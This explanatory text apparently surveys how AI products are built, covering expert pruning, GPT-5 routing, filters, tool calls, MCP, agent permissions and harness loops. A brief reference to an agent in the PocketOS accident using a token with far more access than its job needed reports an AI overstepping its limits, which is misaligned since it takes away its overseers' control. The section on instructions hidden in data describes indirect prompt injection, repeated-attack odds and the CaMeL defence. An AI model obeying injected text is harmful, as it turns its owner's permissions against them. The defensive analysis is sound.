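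Zhou and colleagues pruned individual neurons across all the experts. When they kept 75% of the neurons, the six models retained 91% to 98% of their original performance. Neuron pruning doesn't always beat expert pruning, however, so neurons are not simply the right unit and experts the wrong one. With a quarter of GLM-4.7-Flash removed, the better of their two methods averaged 71.9 on eleven tests, compared with 69.0 for REAP, which prunes whole experts. But with half of Qwen3-30B-A3B removed, REAP averaged 60.8 and their methods 52.7 and 40.2.

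In the Qwen3 case, the sample text used to decide which neurons to keep also affected whether the model could still program. With half its neurons removed, the model solved 0.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. Zhou and colleagues then repeated the pruning with sample text from five fields that require free-form answers, instead of all eleven fields. This version solved 63% with just as many neurons removed, so losing half the neurons did not have to destroy the model's ability to program.

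A pruned model therefore needs its own tests, because nobody can work out its abilities from a list of the deleted experts. Some studies find that a few experts account for much of a model's refusal behaviour, so these tests should cover safety as well as capability.

Developers can make experts more separable if they train for it. Wang, Bhagia and Min did this with EMO, a model with 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active. In an ordinary mixture of experts, the router can send each token to any expert. During EMO's training, the router had to send all the tokens in a document to experts from the same limited pool, for example 32 of the 128, and the size of the pool varied at random from document to document. After this training, tokens that used similar experts fell into groups such as health, news reporting and US politics, even though nobody had labelled the documents by subject.

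EMO's accuracy fell by about 1 point when it kept a quarter of its experts for a given subject, and by about 3 points when it kept an eighth. The full model was roughly as good as the standard mixture, slightly better on MMLU (42.8 against 42.4) and slightly worse on school mathematics problems (12.0 against 13.9). Wang, Bhagia and Min also took out 32 experts, trained them further and put them back. The full model improved, but not to the level the 32 experts had reached as a separate model.

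They suggest that developers could use this method to switch off experts associated with gambling in products for children, or to restrict access to biomedical knowledge. Their experiments don't show that this would work, because they measured how well EMO retains its ability in a subject when the other experts are removed. A safety measure would need the model to lose that ability when the subject's own experts are removed, and other experts might hold enough of the same knowledge to prevent this. EMO is also tiny by current standards, so the results may not carry over to models with trillions of parameters.

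### Experts trained separately and joined later

Some developers train the experts separately before combining them into one model. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of Meta's Llama 2 7B and trained one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. At this stage each copy was a complete language model that could be tested on its own. The mathematics copy solved 39.5% of a set of school problems, up from 14.7% for the original, but its score on a trivia test fell from 58.5% to 37.1%.

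They then combined the copies and the original into one mixture. Each layer had four experts, one from each model's feed-forward network. The attention weights could not stay separate, so the new model used their average. They then trained the mixture on data from all the fields, partly so that the router could learn to choose between experts. The resulting model had an average score of 47.9, compared with 40.7 for the original Llama 2 7B.

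Sukhbaatar and colleagues report that in the process the experts kept only some of their specialisation. For the school mathematics problems, the router mostly picked the code expert and the original Llama expert. In versions without load balancing, it relied heavily on the mathematics expert and hardly used the code expert. The researchers did not test removing an expert, but deleting the code expert would leave other influences of code in place. A quarter of every averaged attention weight comes from the code model, and the joint training exposed the entire network to code.

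Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed their model to avoid this problem. They wanted organisations to contribute to a model without handing over their data, and to be able to withdraw later. It works as follows:

1. A developer trains an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model on public text and gives a copy to every data owner.
2. Each owner adds a second expert to every layer, next to the original feed-forward network. The new expert starts as a copy of the original.
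3. The owner trains only the new expert and its row of the router on private data. The attention weights and the public expert stay frozen.
4. The developer collects the new experts and stacks their router rows into one router. The model is then ready to use, although a short round of router training on public text improves it a little.

Because every owner trains against the same frozen model, the new experts work together without having been trained jointly. A smaller version with four experts averaged 46.7 with this frozen anchor and 38.8 without it. The full version had one public expert and seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone.

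When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks. The private news data had never affected any other weights, so deleting the expert removed the data's influence. This guarantee is much stronger than any possible with an ordinary mixture. The optional router training may weaken it slightly, because that training uses each owner's data to select similar public texts and then adjusts the router rows of all the experts.

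Removing a dataset from FlexOlmo does not necessarily remove the skill it taught. Shi and colleagues also trained an ordinary model on each private dataset. The one trained on mathematics scored 15.8 on programming tests, compared with 1.1 for the public model and 21.0 for the one trained on code. A company that withdrew its code from FlexOlmo could be sure that the model no longer used that code, but the withdrawal would probably not satisfy a regulator who wanted a model that could not program. An owner can swap in a better expert at any time, but only one trained against the same public model. A new public model would presumably require new experts from everyone.

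In the same paper, Shi and colleagues also tested request routing. They kept their specialist models separate and had another language model read each question and choose one of them. The same specialists scored 41.5 on mathematics with one language model as the router and 21.5 with another, while the mathematics model alone scored 50.4. So the choice of router can roughly halve a product's score without any change to the models behind it.

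### Request routers and whole models

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, it used a router to direct requests from hundreds of millions of people. GPT-5 consisted of several models, although OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) calls it "one unified system". A fast model answered most questions and a slower reasoning model took the harder ones. The router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on data such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred and whether the answers were correct.

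OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the launch, gives the models separate names and separate scores. The fast one is gpt-5-main and the reasoning one is gpt-5-thinking. Each also had a "mini" version, a fallback model that took over when a user reached a usage limit. These differences were not small:

- On short factual questions without web access, gpt-5-thinking got 55% right, gpt-5-main 46% and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. The mini model also gave fewer wrong answers than gpt-5-thinking (26% against 40%), because it more often declined to answer.
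- When testers used known tricks to get help with non-violent crime, gpt-5-main produced unsafe output 6.6% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 0.5%.
- OpenAI decided to treat gpt-5-thinking as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, which activated extra safeguards. The decision names that model and not GPT-5 as a whole.

There is no single score for GPT-5 in such a product. If the router sends a share *q*ₘ of the questions to model *m*, and the model answers a fraction *s*ₘ of them correctly, the product's score is

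*S* = Σ *q*ₘ *s*ₘ

With 90% of the factual questions going to gpt-5-main and 10% to gpt-5-thinking, this gives 0.9 × 46 + 0.1 × 55 = 46.9%. An even split gives 50.5%. This calculation is still too simple, because its scores come from a test in which each model answered every question. A router that works well sends the hard questions to the reasoning model, so the formula needs each model's score on the questions it receives. Testers can get those scores only by testing the product with its router switched on.

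The models behind a request router are nevertheless separate parts. OpenAI tested the models one at a time, sold developers direct access to some of them and later replaced them in ChatGPT with newer models. The router is also a separate part. The table compares them with the two kinds of expert.

| | Ordinary expert | Separately trained expert | Model behind a request router |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it receives | One token's vector in one layer | One token's vector in one layer | A user's message and the conversation |
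| Can it be tested alone? | No | Only as part of a complete model, such as the copy it came from | Yes |
| Can it be removed alone? | Yes, but the effects are hard to predict without new tests | FlexOlmo: yes for the data, less surely for the skill. Branch-Train-MiX: not cleanly | Yes, if another model can take its requests |
| Can it be replaced alone? | Not usually. EMO's early result is promising | FlexOlmo: yes, with an expert trained on the same public model. Branch-Train-MiX: probably not without more joint training | Yes, and users may not notice |
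| Is it a separate part? | No | Partly, depending on how the developer trained it | Yes |

### One product name, several models

The GPT-5 launch showed how much users care about which model answers them. Willison (2025), a software developer, reported that consumer accounts lost access to older models as soon as they received GPT-5. Old conversations with GPT-4o, for example, reopened in GPT-5. After protests, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and it was back in their menu by August 12.

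Users also complained that the router was unreliable, and OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing (Fortune, 2025). Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who has studied such routers, told Fortune that he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, though he could not confirm it. Some users suspected OpenAI of using the router to save money. OpenAI soon let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes. Even the thinking mode covered two models, according to The Decoder, because ChatGPT switched users to the smaller GPT-5 Thinking mini after 3,000 messages in a week.

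OpenAI added a second kind of routing, for safety, in September 2025. Willison quotes Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system might switch to a different model mid-chat when the conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. It decided this message by message, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked. A single conversation could therefore contain answers from two models, and a tester who used only harmless prompts would never reach the one used for sensitive topics.

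OpenAI has since cut back the routing for difficult questions. On December 11, 2025, it removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan, who got GPT-5.2 Instant by default (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*). In March 2026 it moved the automatic setting for paying users into a configuration menu (Devicebase, *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT*, 2026). According to OpenAI's help page, the Instant setting on the Plus and Pro plans in the GPT-6 version of ChatGPT no longer switches to a higher level of thinking for complex requests, even if the user asks it to think harder. ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety.

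The router of August 2025 is mostly gone for individual users, but the product name still covers several models. According to the same help page, the thinking levels for paying users go up to GPT-6 Sol and separate Pro models, while free and Go users get GPT-5.6 Luna even when they choose the option to think longer. Two people who each asked ChatGPT a question may therefore have used models of quite different ability.

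The model behind a more specific name can also change. On February 10, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API to give it a more measured tone, but kept the same name. OpenAI announced the change in its release notes, but users who didn't read them would have had no reason to think the model was different. An earlier update to GPT-4o made the model so flattering that OpenAI restored the previous version, again without changing the name. OpenAI can also remove a model from one product and keep it available in another, as it did three days after the GPT-5.2 update, when it retired the GPT-5 models from ChatGPT but left them in the API.

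Such changes affect test results. The GPT-5 system card compares the new models with the latest versions of older ones, such as o3, and warns that the older models' scores may differ slightly from those published at launch. Anyone who compares a GPT-5 score from the card with an o3 score from another report may unknowingly be using a different version of o3 from the one tested for the card.

Users cannot always tell from OpenAI's own pages which model they have. According to AI Toolbox's third-party guide *ChatGPT Models Explained* (2026), on October 28, 2026 the help article still listed GPT-5.6 Luna for free users, while the release notes and the pricing page listed GPT-6 Luna. The guide attributes the mismatch to a gradual rollout that had not reached every account. A useful report of a ChatGPT test therefore gives the date, the plan, the thinking level and, if the product shows it, the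 exact model, even where the law would treat all these variants as one model.

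## How instructions, filters and tool calls connect a model to the world

Two people who use the same model can get different answers, because the surrounding software adds text to each request and may block or replace the reply. The software also supplies the model's tools. Granados writes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026) that without tools, the model lists the steps and the user has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email.

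### What the software adds to a request

A user's message usually reaches the model together with other text. In the formula for the next token's probability, the text so far then has four parts:

*p*(next token | *s*, *r*, *m*, *u*; *θ*)

where *s* stands for the system instructions, *r* for retrieved documents, *m* for stored memory, *u* for the conversation including the new message, and *θ*, as before, for the weights. The weights are the same for every customer. Everything else can change from one request to the next, and the software joins it all into a single sequence of tokens.

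The application's builder can use system instructions to give the model a role, a tone, today's date, a list of forbidden subjects or a rule that large refunds need a manager. The builder can rewrite them in a minute, and the change affects the next request. But instructions only make some outputs more likely; they don't guarantee them. Developers train models to give system instructions priority over text from users and documents. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes one method. Because this priority is a learned tendency, an unusual message can sometimes defeat it.

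Retrieval supplies facts that the model never learned or that have changed since its training. In a common design, software cuts a company's documents into passages, and an embedding model, which is a separate and usually much smaller network, turns each passage into a vector. It does the same with the user's question. The software then compares the question *q* with each passage *d*:

similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

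The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the question is (1, 2), a passage at (2, 3) scores 0.99 and a passage at (3, 0) scores 0.45. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The software pastes the few highest-scoring passages into the prompt.

A shop that replaces its refund policy in the document store will get answers based on the new policy immediately, without retraining the model. If the search finds last year's policy instead, the model may repeat it accurately and still be wrong, and a better model would not fix that. Singapore AISI recommends testing components separately when a system performs badly. If private data leaks, for example, engineers need to know whether it leaked through a tool or in the final answer before they can decide which safeguard to repair.

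Memory is text that the software saves from earlier conversations and adds to later ones. ChatGPT can also use connected apps to personalise its answers, but OpenAI says some sources and research workflows prevent it from saving new memories. Digital Watch's *OpenAI tests financial data integration in ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT keeps financial memories separately and that users can view or delete them. A tester with a new account therefore tests a slightly different system from the one a long-standing customer uses, so Singapore AISI advises evaluators to reproduce the memory layer, including past interactions that may affect behaviour.

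### Filters before and after the model

An input filter examines a request before the model processes it. It may be a list of rules or another trained model that estimates how likely the request is to be harmful. The software can then pass the request on, refuse it or send it to a different model. The order of the layers varies between products. Some check only the user's message, while others retrieve documents first and scan those too. An output filter examines the model's text and can withhold it or replace it with a standard refusal.

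According to OpenAI's *Privacy and policies*, the company runs additional checks on biological and cybersecurity requests, which can delay a response or keep content from appearing. The checks cover ChatGPT, Codex and the API, the programming interface for developers. The results of testing a model through the API can therefore reflect the filters as well as the model.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of a set of dangerous requests, and the output filter misses a tenth of those answers. Harmful text then reaches the user for 0.5% of the requests. The filter's miss rate is hard to know, however. A filter that catches 90% of plainly harmful text in a laboratory test may catch a smaller share of answers to disguised requests, because a disguise that gets past the model may also get past the filter. Stricter filters also block more harmless requests. A filter that wrongly blocks 1%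 of them blocks 10,000 in every million.

Filters change what users receive, but the model can still produce the blocked text. Anyone who can download the weights can run them without the filters.

### One tool call from start to finish

Instructions, documents and filters affect what a model writes. Its output has to reach a tool to affect anything else. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a customer who bought a television a few weeks ago that now costs $300 less. The company's new personal agent, called a dot, notices the lower price, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the customer approves, starts a refund request. If the shop provided a tool for such requests, a call to it would go through six steps.

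**1. Description.** The harness puts a description of the tool into the prompt. The description includes a schema, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts and their types:

```json
{
  "name": "request_refund",
  "description": "Ask the shop to refund part of an order",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "maximum": 500 }
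    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

**2. Structured output.** The model produces text that names the tool and fills in the arguments. Nothing has happened to the order yet.

```json
{
  "name": "request_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "TV-4417", "amount": 300 }
}
```

**3. Parsing and validation.** Software turns the text into data and checks it against the schema. It rejects a call with a missing order number, an amount written as "three hundred" or a request for $900.

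**4. Permission check.** The harness checks whether this agent is allowed to make this call for this user. Because the call involves money, the harness may show the customer the shop, order and amount, and wait for approval.

**5. Execution.** The harness sends the call to the shop's software, which should make its own checks, such as whether the customer owns order TV-4417 and whether the price-match period has ended.

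**6. Result.** The harness adds the shop's reply to the prompt and runs the model again.

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "Request 88 received. Reply due in 3 days." }
  ],
  "isError": false
}
```

The model then writes either another call or a message to the customer. The shop has only received a request, so a message saying the customer got $300 back would be false, even though every step worked.

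### How models learn to write calls

Models learn the general skill of calling tools in training, but they usually meet a particular tool for the first time in the prompt. An early method appears in *Toolformer* (2023) by Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues. They had a model insert possible calls to tools such as a calculator, a search engine and a calendar into ordinary text. Software ran the calls and kept those that made the words that followed easier to predict. The rule was to keep a call if

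*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ *τ*

Here *L*⁺ is the model's prediction error on the following words when it has the call and its result. *L*⁻ is the lower of two errors without the result, one with the call in the text and one without it. *τ* is the threshold for keeping a call. If a calculator's result lowers the error from 2.3 to 1.1 and the threshold is 1, the call stays because the drop of 1.2 exceeds the threshold. The researchers then trained the model on the text with the useful calls left in.

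Developers now commonly train models on example transcripts that contain tool calls and their results. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with real or simulated tools and training makes the successful outputs more probable. This training also teaches the model when not to call a tool, for instance when the user has not yet given an order number.

Training leaves some malformed calls, and constrained decoding can remove them. Before choosing each token, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid call. It sets the probability of all others to zero and scales up the rest:

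*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*v*)

The sum runs over the set of allowed tokens, and *t* is one of them. Suppose the next token should begin the refund amount, and the model gives 45% to "300", 15% to "30" and 40% to an opening quotation mark. The schema requires a number, so the software removes the quotation mark. The probability of "300" rises to 75%, and that of "30" to 25%. The output is now certain to have the right type, but the wrong amount has also become more likely.

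OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that training brought a version of GPT-4o to 93% on the company's test of complicated schemas, and that adding constrained decoding brought it to 100%. Constrained decoding is part of the service that runs the model, so the same weights may produce malformed calls with one provider and none with another.

### The Model Context Protocol

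Connecting ten applications to twenty services could take up to 200 separate connectors, but only 30 implementations if each application and service supports a common standard. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as such a standard. By July 2026 its main software kits had almost half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains it. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so the number of people using MCP is much smaller.

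MCP has three roles. The host is the application, such as a chatbot or code editor. It contains one or more clients, each of which handles a connection to a server. The server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's computer or on another company's machines. A client requests a server's list of tools, the host gives the descriptions to the model, and the client forwards the model's calls to the server, so the server never needs to communicate with the model directly. The host controls which connections are allowed and enforces the rules on consent, as Model Context Protocol describes.

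Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit how often clients can call them and clean up their outputs. It only recommends that the application show the user the inputs, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and keep a human in the loop who can refuse a call. These recommendations use the word "should", which in technical standards means a strong recommendation that allows exceptions. A product that never asks the user before making a purchase can therefore still comply with MCP.

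The July 2026 version of the protocol removed sessions. Each request now contains everything the server needs to process it, much as each call to a model contains the whole conversation. A server that needs to track something, such as a shopping basket, gives it an identifier, and the model must repeat that identifier in later calls. The server should check on each call that the caller is allowed to use the basket, because a model can copy the wrong identifier and an attacker might guess one.

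A server can also interrupt a call to ask for a missing detail or a confirmation. The client then sends the original call again with the answer attached. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* warns, citing May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency, that MCP does not itself guarantee that repeating a call is harmless. If the first refund request went through but the reply got lost, a repeat could issue a second refund. The shop has to recognise duplicates, for example by giving each request a unique number.

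Servers may change their list of tools at any time. The list may also depend on the caller's permissions, so two customers of the same product can have different tools. In ChatGPT's business versions, administrators can automatically accept all of an app's new actions, only those that read data, or none. Some apps do not support this control, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls security and compliance for plugins and apps*. A safety assessment of such a product can therefore go out of date even if neither the model nor the application has changed.

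### Who runs the tool

A tool can belong to the model's developer, the application's builder or someone else, and this affects which parts a test covers. When the model's developer runs a web search tool on its own servers, the builder sends one request and receives an answer that already draws on the search results. From outside, the search looks like part of the model. A test run this way scores the model and the search engine together, and the score can change if the developer improves the search engine.

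When the builder provides the tool, the model service returns the call and waits. The builder's code can log the call, alter it or refuse to run it. If the tool comes from another company, that company writes the description the model receives, runs the code and composes the result.

| | Developer's tool | Builder's tool | Third party's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Web search inside the model service | A shop's function for looking up orders in its own chatbot | An MCP server run by an airline |
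| Who writes the description? | The developer | The builder | The third party |
| Who can stop a call? | The developer | The builder | The builder or the third party |
| Who receives the arguments, if the developer hosts the model? | The developer | The developer and the builder | All three |
| What should a test of the tool include? | The model service | The model and the builder's code | The outside service or a faithful copy of it |

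The user may not be able to see these boundaries. In ChatGPT, third-party developers can add a widget, such as a form or a chart, that appears inside the conversation, so part of what looks like ChatGPT is another company's software. The widget runs in a sandbox that OpenAI controls and gets no permissions beyond those its tools declare.

### Permissions in a consumer agent

OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026. They first ran on an existing model, GPT-6 Astra, and each had its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). A dot starts with context from the user's ChatGPT memory, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, and works with the apps the user connects. OpenAI puts the number of available apps at over 4,000 (Reynar, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, 2026). When idle, the dot searches the connected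 apps for useful things to do, using only tools that cannot change anything. One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to send an invoice, prepared it, and sent it after he approved.

Several parties decide what a dot may do with, say, an email account. The email provider grants a set of permissions when the user connects the account. In a company, an administrator may exclude some of them. The user then chooses how often ChatGPT has to ask. Roughly,

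available actions = (granted by the provider) ∩ (enabled by the workspace) ∩ (allowed by safety rules)

where ∩ means that an action must be in every set. If the provider allows reading, sending and deleting, and the employer enables only reading and sending, the dot cannot delete anything. The user's setting determines which of the remaining actions need approval. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow all actions. Not every app or account offers all four. With the second, the dot would read email freely but ask before sending any.

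Lowering this setting leaves the access that the provider granted in place. To withdraw it, the user has to disconnect the account and may also need to unlink it on the provider's side. Until then, the account would still accept the agent's commands if something went wrong with the approval software. In the PocketOS accident, similarly, the agent found a token with far more access than its job required.

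Access differs greatly between apps. Digital Watch reports that ChatGPT's connection to financial accounts can read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but cannot see full account numbers or control the accounts. For Gmail and Google Calendar, OpenAI requests permissions well beyond reading (Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026)). An agent that misunderstood its user could therefore send an embarrassing email, but could not use the financial connection to move money.

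Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that since December 2, 2026, dots have also been able to sign in to websites through a password manager, and that US Plus subscribers can approve purchases in ChatGPT. An agent that signs in to a website usually gets all the account holder's rights, whereas an app connection can be limited to reading. When an agent signs in, any limits therefore have to come from its own software. OpenAI lets users write custom rules and runs a separate check before a dot acts, according to its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

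OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, which covers the related agents that OpenAI sells to companies, says that the practical boundary around data depends on the permissions in the source systems, the access each app has, the connectors an administrator enables and the way the agent signs in. None of these is a property of the model, so two companies could use identical agents and expose very different amounts of data.

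The user's approval leaves some privacy questions open, because an inbox or calendar also contains other people's information. In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, a response to an earlier OpenAI agent, Privacy International asks what happens to the data of the user's family and employer. Someone who emails a user of Dots has not chosen to have an agent read the message, and may never find out that one did.

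### Malformed calls and wrong arguments

MCP distinguishes protocol errors from tool execution errors. A protocol error means the request itself was unusable, for example because it named a tool that does not exist. A tool execution error means the tool received the call but could not complete it, perhaps because the travel date was in the past. Applications should return execution errors to the model, since it can often correct the date and try again. Tools can also return malformed data or go offline, and Singapore AISI lists both among the risks to test.

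Wrong arguments are harder to catch than malformed calls. If the model writes TV-4471 instead of TV-4417, the call has the right format, and the shop may accept it if both orders belong to the customer. Catching the mistake requires comparing the call with what the customer intended. An approval card helps if it shows the product's name and not just the number.

Benchmarks measure these abilities in different ways. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) compares many of a model's calls with a list of acceptable ones. In its tests, leading models did very well on single calls but had more trouble with memory, long tasks and deciding when to act. Other benchmarks check the final state of a database or file instead of the individual calls. Singapore AISI recommends checking the sequence of calls if the agent has to follow a fixed procedure, and the outcome if several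 routes are acceptable.

Some results from 2025 and 2026 are:

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telecom | Solve a simulated customer's phone problems | GPT-5: 96.7% (August 2025) |
| MCP-Universe | Complete tasks with real MCP servers, such as navigation and financial analysis | GPT-5: 43.7% (August 2025) |
| MCPMark | Complete 127 tasks in services such as Notion and GitHub | GPT-5 at medium effort: 52.6% (September 2025) |
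| MCP Atlas | Combine tools from many real servers | Claude Opus 4.7: about 77% (April 2026) |

The first three results come from GPT-5, so a statement that a model "calls tools with 97% accuracy" means little without the name of the test. Scores can also rise very quickly, as *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that no model had scored above 49% on the telecom test two months earlier. These models are now several generations old, and current ones probably do better on the harder tests too.

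Small errors add up over long tasks. MCPMark tasks took an average of 17 tool calls. If each call had a 97% chance of being right and a single mistake ruined the task, an agent would complete a 17-call task only about 60% of the time (0.97¹⁷). This is a rough guide, because real agents can often recover from a mistake and their errors are not independent.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also measured consistency on MCPMark by running each task four times. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 33.9% of tasks. If every task had been equally difficult and every attempt independent, the figure would have been 0.526⁴, or about 8%. So the model could do about a third of the tasks fairly dependably, and much of its failure was concentrated in the others. An agent with a mediocre average may therefore serve a customer well if the customer needs one of the dependable tasks.

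The grader affects the score too. Anthropic first reported about 60% for Claude Opus 4.6 on MCP Atlas. Two months later it reported about 76% for the same model, after Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, revised its grading.

### Instructions hidden in data

An agent that reads email or websites receives text from strangers. Because commands and data arrive in the same sequence of tokens, a stranger can write a sentence that the model treats as an instruction. The agent might then use its owner's permissions for the stranger's purposes. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The text can be in a document, a web page, the result of a tool call or the description of a third-party tool. MCP requires applications to distrust a server's annotations about how its tools behave, unless they trust the server. Otherwise a permission check might let through a tool that deletes files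 because the server labeled it read-only.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison identifies a particularly dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. A single email account with permission to send provides all three.

Developers train models to ignore such instructions and use filters to detect them. Both help, but an attacker can keep trying. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and an attacker makes 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Asking the user to approve each action adds protection, but people who see dozens of approval requests a day may stop reading them.

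A stronger approach prevents untrusted text from choosing the actions. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe a system called CaMeL that uses two models. In the television example, it would work like this:

1. The first model receives only the customer's request. It writes a short program that finds the order, looks up the current price and requests a refund of the difference.
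2. The second model reads the shop's web page and extracts the price. It has no tools, so it cannot act on any instruction in the page.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each tool call, the software applies fixed rules. One rule might be that the order number must come from the customer's own purchase history.

The web page can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote it without seeing the page. This protection comes from how the software connects the parts, so it would hold even if the second model treated everything it read as true. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel work, compared with 84% for a system without the defence.

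The design still lets false data through. A page with the wrong price leads to a refund request for the wrong amount, unless a rule catches it. The design is also less suited to requests whose steps depend on outside text. If the customer says "do whatever my landlord's email asks", the first model can't write the program without letting the email's text influence the steps.

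## How a harness turns a model into an agent

A single tool call rarely finishes a task. To repair a program, a model has to read files, change them, run tests and react to the results, so the harness has to run it again after every step. Anthropic distinguishes the two in its glossary: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

### The loop

In outline, the loop looks like this:

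```
history = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request
repeat:
    if history is close to the model's length limit:
        history = shorten(history)
    output = model(history)
    add output to history
    if output contains no tool call:
        stop and show output to the user
    for each call in output:
        if allowed(call):
            result = run(call)
        else:
            result = "permission denied"
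        add result to history
    if the step limit or the budget has run out:
        stop and report an error
```

The model appears only in the line `output = model(history)`. The rest is ordinary software, and its developers have to decide what `shorten` and `allowed` do and what the limits are.

Claude Code and Codex both follow this outline, but their makers define "turn" differently. Anthropic uses it for one pass through the loop, while Bolin uses it for everything between a user's message and the final answer, which can include hundreds of tool calls. A limit of 30 turns therefore means little unless we know which definition applies.

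### What stays in the prompt

The history grows at every step, and the harness normally sends all of it each time. Suppose a prompt starts at 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. Over 50 steps the harness sends almost 3 million tokens, although only 108,000 of them are new. Prompt caching avoids most of the repeated work, but only while the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same.

Bolin describes how this constrains Codex. If a user changes the agent's permissions halfway through a session, Codex adds a message at the end of the prompt and leaves the old one in place, so the prompt contains both the old and the new permissions. An early version of Codex listed outside tools in an inconsistent order, which made the cache useless even when the tools had not changed.

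Harnesses save space in the model's context by leaving information out. Claude Code, for example, normally loads only the names of MCP tools and adds a tool's full description when the model needs it. It also inserts text the user didn't write, such as a note that a file has changed since the model last read it.

The harness eventually has to shorten a long conversation history, which developers call compaction. Claude Code replaces the older part with a summary and keeps the most recent exchanges. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. If a programmer's first message included "don't touch the payments folder" and the summary omits it, the model no longer has that rule. Anthropic therefore advises users to put lasting rules in a project file, which the harness adds to every request. If a single file is so large that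 it refills the context window right after each summary, Claude Code stops summarizing after a few attempts and shows an error.

### Errors, limits and approval

A model can often recover from a tool's error message, but some failures never reach the model. If output from a Claude Code helper agent stops arriving for long enough, the harness restarts the agent from the same prompt. According to Anthropic, the restarted agent has no record of the first run, but any files changed in that run stay changed. The agent may therefore find half-finished work that isn't described in its prompt.

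The loop ends as soon as an output contains no tool call, so it can end by accident. If a model writes "Next I will run the tests" but omits the call, the harness treats the task as finished. Wiedmann and colleagues used a stricter rule in their experiments, counting a run as complete only if the agent called a `finish` tool before its time ran out.

Anthropic's development kit sets no limit on steps or spending unless the builder adds one. It labels each run with the reason it ended, and the label "success" means only that the model finished normally, whether or not the program works. A run that hits a limit gets an error label, even if it was one step from a correct answer. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that a failed test may reflect a broken harness or an ambiguous task rather than a lack of ability.

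The `allowed` step may involve a person. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user has to approve file edits and terminal commands. Another mode lets the agent edit files freely but still requires approval for most other commands, and a planning mode lets it explore and propose changes without making them. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking anyone. Interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode. The classifier is itself a model, so the product includes a second model that controls what the first one may do.

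Builders can add their own checks, called hooks, which run before a tool call and can block it even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. Claude Code also copies files before it edits them, so the user can restore the old versions. It can't do this for remote systems, such as the database that PocketOS lost, so the permission check matters much more there.

### From ReAct to coding agents

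The loop is older than these products. Wiedmann and colleagues trace theirs to ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting"), a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2023. The prompt contained a few worked examples in which written thoughts alternated with actions and their results. To answer questions using Wikipedia, for example, the model could search for a page, look up a phrase on it or finish with an answer. Software carried out each action and added the result to the prompt.

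ReAct keeps the model's reasoning in the prompt so that later steps can build on it. Wiedmann and colleagues treat this as a setting that a harness can change. In one version of their agent, the model acts without writing any reasoning. In another, it reasons at each step, but the harness discards the reasoning before the next. In the ReAct version, the reasoning stays in the prompt. The Claude Code bug of March 2026, which cleared old reasoning at every turn, in effect accidentally switched the harness from keeping the reasoning to discarding it.

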